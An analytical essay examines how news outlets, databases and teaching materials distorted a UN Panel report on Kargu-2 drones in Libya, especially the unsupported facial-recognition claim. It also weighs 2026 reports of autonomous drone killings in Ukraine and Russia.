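The Panel of Experts published its report in March 2021, but hardly anyone noticed its two sentences on autonomous weapons until two articles drew attention to them in late May. David Hambling's article in New Scientist was headlined "Drones may have attacked humans fully autonomously for the first time", and Zachary Kallenborn's in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists was headlined "Was a flying killer robot used in Libya? Quite possibly". *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, credits these two writers with the first reports. DroneDJ's *Autonomous ‘killer drone’ hunted down human targets*, published on 30 May, credits Aviation Week as well as New Scientist.

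Neither headline mentions faces, and the passages other outlets quoted from Kallenborn's article are about software that classifies objects such as school buses, tractors and tanks. But Hambling had also written the June 2020 Forbes article, which suggested that the Kargu could seek out individuals by face. Anyone who looked up the drone after reading New Scientist would probably have found that article or one of the 2019 stories about the same interview.

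### How the UN wording changed

Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun*, published on 29 May, opens by stating flatly that a drone that can choose its own targets "attacked soldiers" in Libya. Strictly, the part about choosing targets describes what the drone can do, so the sentence would be true even if a soldier had steered it by hand. Axios then added the qualifiers "if confirmed" and "may have". When it quoted the Panel, it replaced "remotely", the only word in the phrase that suggests an operator, with an ellipsis. It said it was unclear whether anyone had died, but thought the experts had implied that someone had.

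The New York Post was much less careful. Its headline that day was "Killer drone 'hunted down a human target' without being told to", and Fox News republished the story. According to the Post, the Panel said a drone had attacked a human target "without being specifically ordered to". The Panel had written about convoys and retreating troops, not a single target, and had not described anyone's orders. The Post also wrote that the drones were in a "highly effective" autonomous mode. The Panel had used those words to describe the combined use of armed drones and autonomous weapons to defeat Pantsir air defence systems.

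Two days later, Lionel (2021) reported a death in *World in shock as “killer drone” hunts and kill on its own*. The article reused the Post's sentence about the human target, including its accidental repetition of "last year".

Other writers shortened the Panel's sentence so that it seemed to blame autonomous weapons alone. The Panel had named two kinds of attacker, ordinary armed drones "or" autonomous weapons. The CNET story excerpted in Slashdot's *Autonomous Drone Attacked Soldiers in Libya All on Its Own* leaves the armed drones out of the quotation without marking the cut. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, removes the same words in its *Response to report of killer robots in Libya*, but marks the cut with dots. The campaign also wrote that the UN had "revealed" the use of autonomous weapons, which is a stronger claim than the Panel's text supports.

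The Daily Star's *New era of robot war may be underway unnoticed* attributed the quoted phrase "autonomous mode" to the UN report, but the phrase does not appear in the Panel's English account of the fighting. The column was more careful about the targets, which it described as convoys and "other vehicles", and it did not say that the drones had picked out people.

Several outlets kept the doubts. Despite its confident headline, KPBS's *A Military Drone With A Mind Of Its Own*, which the San Diego station took from the radio network NPR, quotes the Panel's sentence with both kinds of attacker and says that the Panel did not explicitly report any deaths. NPR quoted two sceptics, Jack McDonald and Ulrike Franke. Franke, of the European Council on Foreign Relations, wondered why this story had "gotten so much traction", since armies had long used loitering munitions.

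The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time* used "may have" in the headline but added "without being instructed to". It correctly described the drone's software as object classification.

The New York Times' *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* (2021), published on 3 June, is the most careful of the big newspaper stories. The UN declined to comment, and STM did not respond. Kallenborn told the paper that the drone had clearly been used in the war, but that it was unclear whether it had been allowed to select its own target, or whether it had harmed anyone while doing so.

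Even the careful outlets turned the Panel's passage into a single attack by a single drone. The New York Times wrote of a drone that attacked soldiers "during a battle", and NPR of "a March 2020 skirmish". The Panel had described a retreat that lasted for weeks and involved several kinds of weapon, without identifying any particular attack. The news accounts made it natural to ask whether the attack was the first of its kind and how many people had died, but the report did not contain enough information to answer either question.

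Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'* (2021) is unusual because it contains new evidence. Anonymous Turkish military sources told Al-Monitor that Kargu-2s had been used in Libya more than once. They said the drones flew to the target area autonomously, but that operators on the ground then decided whether to strike.

The first half of that account is more credible because it is an admission that a weapon Turkey had no right to send was in Libya. Turkish officers would be expected to say the second half whether or not it was true, but it is more specific than the public denials by STM and the Turkish procurement agency, since it describes how crews used the drones in Libya.

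Theatrum Belli reasonably asked how the Panel could know that the drones had flown on their own when it had no equipment for intercepting their radio signals. Even an intercept would only partly answer the question, since an operator could have picked the target before the signals stopped.

By 7 June the coverage had added further claims. In *Possible First Use of AI-Armed Drones Triggers Alarm Bells*, written for Voice of America, Dettmer (2021) said the UN had issued the report "last week", though its actual date was three months earlier. Dettmer wrote that the Panel had found that Kargu-2s launched "so-called swarm attacks" and that this was the first successful attack by drones with AI. Swarms appear in STM's advertising but not in the Panel's account of the fighting. Dettmer also wrote that remnants of a Kargu-2 were found later, which would help to show that the drone was in Libya but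 not how it chose a target.

### Where the faces came in

The American magazine Reason joined the two sources most clearly, in *Autonomous 'Slaughterbot' Drones Reportedly Attack Libyans Using Facial Recognition Tech*. The article first quotes both of the Panel's sentences in full, including the mention of armed drones that CNET left out. It takes them to mean that the drones would "identify and attack specific targets" without further human intervention. The next paragraph covers Murat İkinci's interview with Hürriyet, in which he said that STM's drones "all have artificial intelligence and have face recognition systems".

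Reason connected the two paragraphs only in its headline, with the word "using". It did not cite anyone who said that the drones in Libya had recognised faces.

The rest of the second paragraph repeats the mistaken weight and the 15 km range from the 2019 coverage, which shows how old its material was. Reason quoted İkinci's remark directly, whereas Daily Sabah had only paraphrased it. The quotation makes it more likely that he said the drones had face recognition, but it does not show what the system could do.

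Biometric Update's *Like a nightmare come true* joins the two sources in a single sentence and attributes the result to the UN. It says the Panel's experts claimed that the Libyan prime minister had sent up at least one Kargu-2 with loitering munitions "and apparently facial recognition". The experts did not claim this, and a reader would take "apparently" as doubt about the UN's finding, not as a sign that the UN had never mentioned facial recognition. The sentence also dates the order to April 2019, which is when Haftar attacked Tripoli, and has the Kargu-2 carrying loitering munitions when it is one. Biometric Update had reported in 2019 that Kargus used facial recognition to detect people, so its writers may have assumed that this one did.

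*Deadly Drones Act Alone*, from deeplearning.ai's newsletter The Batch, makes a milder version of the connection by describing the attack in Libya and then listing the drone's features, including face-recognition algorithms "to find and strike targets". The newsletter warned that the Panel had not specified whether the drones killed anyone, but gave no similar warning about facial recognition. In a paragraph that begins with the UN report, PRP Channel wrote that the forces fighting Haftar used drones with AI, "including facial recognition technology". Dettmer attributed the facial-recognition claim to STM and put it a few paragraphs below the attack, which is fairer, though readers could still easily connect the two.

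The table compares nine of the stories.

| Outlet | Did the drone choose its own target? | How many drones? | Did anyone die? | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | "May have" | One | Unclear, but implied | Not mentioned |
| Fox News, from the New York Post | Yes | One, then several | Not stated | Not mentioned |
| KPBS, from NPR | Unclear | One | UN gives no deaths | Not mentioned |
| The Independent | "May have" | One | No details | Not mentioned |
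| The New York Times | "May have" | One | UN gives no deaths | Not mentioned |
| Dettmer, for Voice of America | Yes, then "if" | Swarms | Not stated | A feature STM claimed |
| Reason | Programmed to | Several | Not stated | Used, according to the headline |
| Biometric Update | "If true" | At least one | Casualties, deaths unknown | "Apparently", credited to the UN |
| *Deadly Drones Act Alone* | "May have" | Several | UN does not specify | A feature of the drone |

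Of the general news outlets in the table, only Voice of America mentioned faces. The claim appeared mostly in technology and opinion outlets, including a trade publication about biometrics.

### Why the inference fails

The claim rests on two premises, that the Kargu-2 has facial recognition and that someone used Kargu-2s against soldiers in Libya. Even if both are true, it does not follow that the drones used facial recognition on those soldiers, because a Kargu-2 crew could attack without it.

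İkinci was describing a batch of drones for the Turkish army, and there is no evidence that the Kargu-2s in Libya came from that batch or had the same software. The claim is true only if the facial recognition system worked by the spring of 2020, the drones sent to Libya had it, and a crew loaded photographs and switched it on. Giving each condition a generous 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones were met, makes the chance of all three one in eight. That estimate leaves out whether the camera could see a face well enough.

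STM also advertised swarms, a night camera and a choice of warheads. The same reasoning would let a writer claim, without further evidence, that the drones in Libya attacked at night, with any of those warheads, and in swarms, which Dettmer did report.

Kallenborn distinguished what the drone had done autonomously from what it could do. According to George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren't science fiction* (2021), he said nobody knew whether it had attacked people autonomously, "but we know the weapon can". It is doubtful that the drone could even recognize faces. UNIDIR attributed the claim that it could use facial features to the manufacturer, and compared the trustworthiness of such marketing with that of an embargo-breaker's denials. UNIDIR thought the drones could probably tell people from cars and buildings.

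### The comparison with *Slaughterbots*

Reason's article begins with the 2017 film *Slaughterbots* and says the UN report may have brought the film's fiction a step closer to reality. It also quotes a tweet about the report by Max Tegmark, who used the hashtag "#slaughterbots". Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group that released the film.

The comparison with the film is partly fair. The Kargu-2 is a small quadcopter with an explosive charge, and if the Panel was right, it could look for a target without a radio link. But the drones in the film use facial recognition to find specific people the killers have chosen, while in the Panel's account the targets were convoys and retreating troops, regardless of who the individual soldiers were.

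Fortune (2022) described campaigners' fear that swarms of these weapons could kill everyone in an area, kill everyone with certain ethnic features, or assassinate individuals by facial recognition. If an autonomous attack did happen in Libya, it was closest to the first of these. The film is about the last, which probably made the detail about faces seem to fit the Libya story.

### Databases and teaching materials

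*Incident 121* is the story's entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI. Its title, "Autonomous Kargu-2 Drone Allegedly Remotely Used to Hunt down Libyan Soldiers", describes the drone as both autonomous and remotely used. The summary says that the system allegedly "harmed Libyan soldiers", although NPR and The New York Times, two of the entry's sources, both pointed out that the Panel had reported no casualties. The entry lists four articles, but at least three of them rely on the same few sentences from the Panel, so they are not four independent reports of an attack.

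The case in the ICRC's teaching collection opens with the cautious statement that such a weapon "might have been deployed" against retreating fighters in Libya, but the next sentence refers to "the attack" as if it had certainly happened. Rešlová does include a warning, which applies to the whole collection, that the facts in some texts may not be proven and that the editors chose the texts for the legal questions they raise. Such a case can be useful to law students even if the attack never took place, but citing it as evidence of the attack is a misuse.

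Some coverage remained more cautious, such as *Libyan Attack May Have Introduced AI-Powered Weapons to Africa's Battlefields*, which ADF, a military magazine about Africa, published in March 2022. The article mentioned facial recognition as something that communications companies sell for tracking people.

### The Ukrainian test reported in 2026

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* reported a better documented candidate for the first autonomous killing. The source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker who spoke to the magazine at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. He said that about two years earlier, Ukrainian forces had sent ten quadcopters to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in a "Terminator mode", with nobody watching.

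Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) repeats his explanation that there was no connection to the drones and no video. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. Human-piloted drones later flew over the area to check the result, reported as "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) gives the toll as two Russian soldiers.

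The evidence is one man's account and a check from the air. That part of the front was heavily contested, so another weapon could have killed the soldiers seen dead beside a truck. Kokhanovskyy also has an interest in the subject, because he wants Ukraine to relax its ban on fully autonomous targeting and is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) noted in August that Kyiv had not confirmed the test and was unlikely to.

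Still, this is much more than anyone has produced for Libya. A named person from the industry has described how many drones there were, roughly where they went, what instructions they had and what happened to the link. He said the drones were to attack whatever they found, so his account does not involve facial recognition either.

OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, calls the test the "first confirmed instance" of AI systems causing deaths in combat. "Confirmed" is too strong for one man's account. But if the Ukrainian deaths in 2024 were the first confirmed, nobody had confirmed any in Libya in 2020, though some may have occurred. New Scientist's two headlines are also compatible, since the 2021 headline was about drones that may have attacked people and the 2026 headline was about drones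 that killed them.

Small Wars Journal wrote in August that the test, if confirmed, would be the first publicly reported use of such weapons against people. That overlooks the 2021 coverage of Libya. A reader commenting on the Tom's Hardware article remembered Libya, and suggested that the difference in Ukraine was that the people who launched the drones had admitted it.

In a later case, Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage of a small Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July, along with the remains of several other drones. According to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which relays a New York Times report, they believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reported that the drone carried a small Nvidia computer.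 But the drone was trying to reach a petrol station when it hit a wall, and its debris killed the three people, so the computer did not choose them as targets even if it chose the petrol station.
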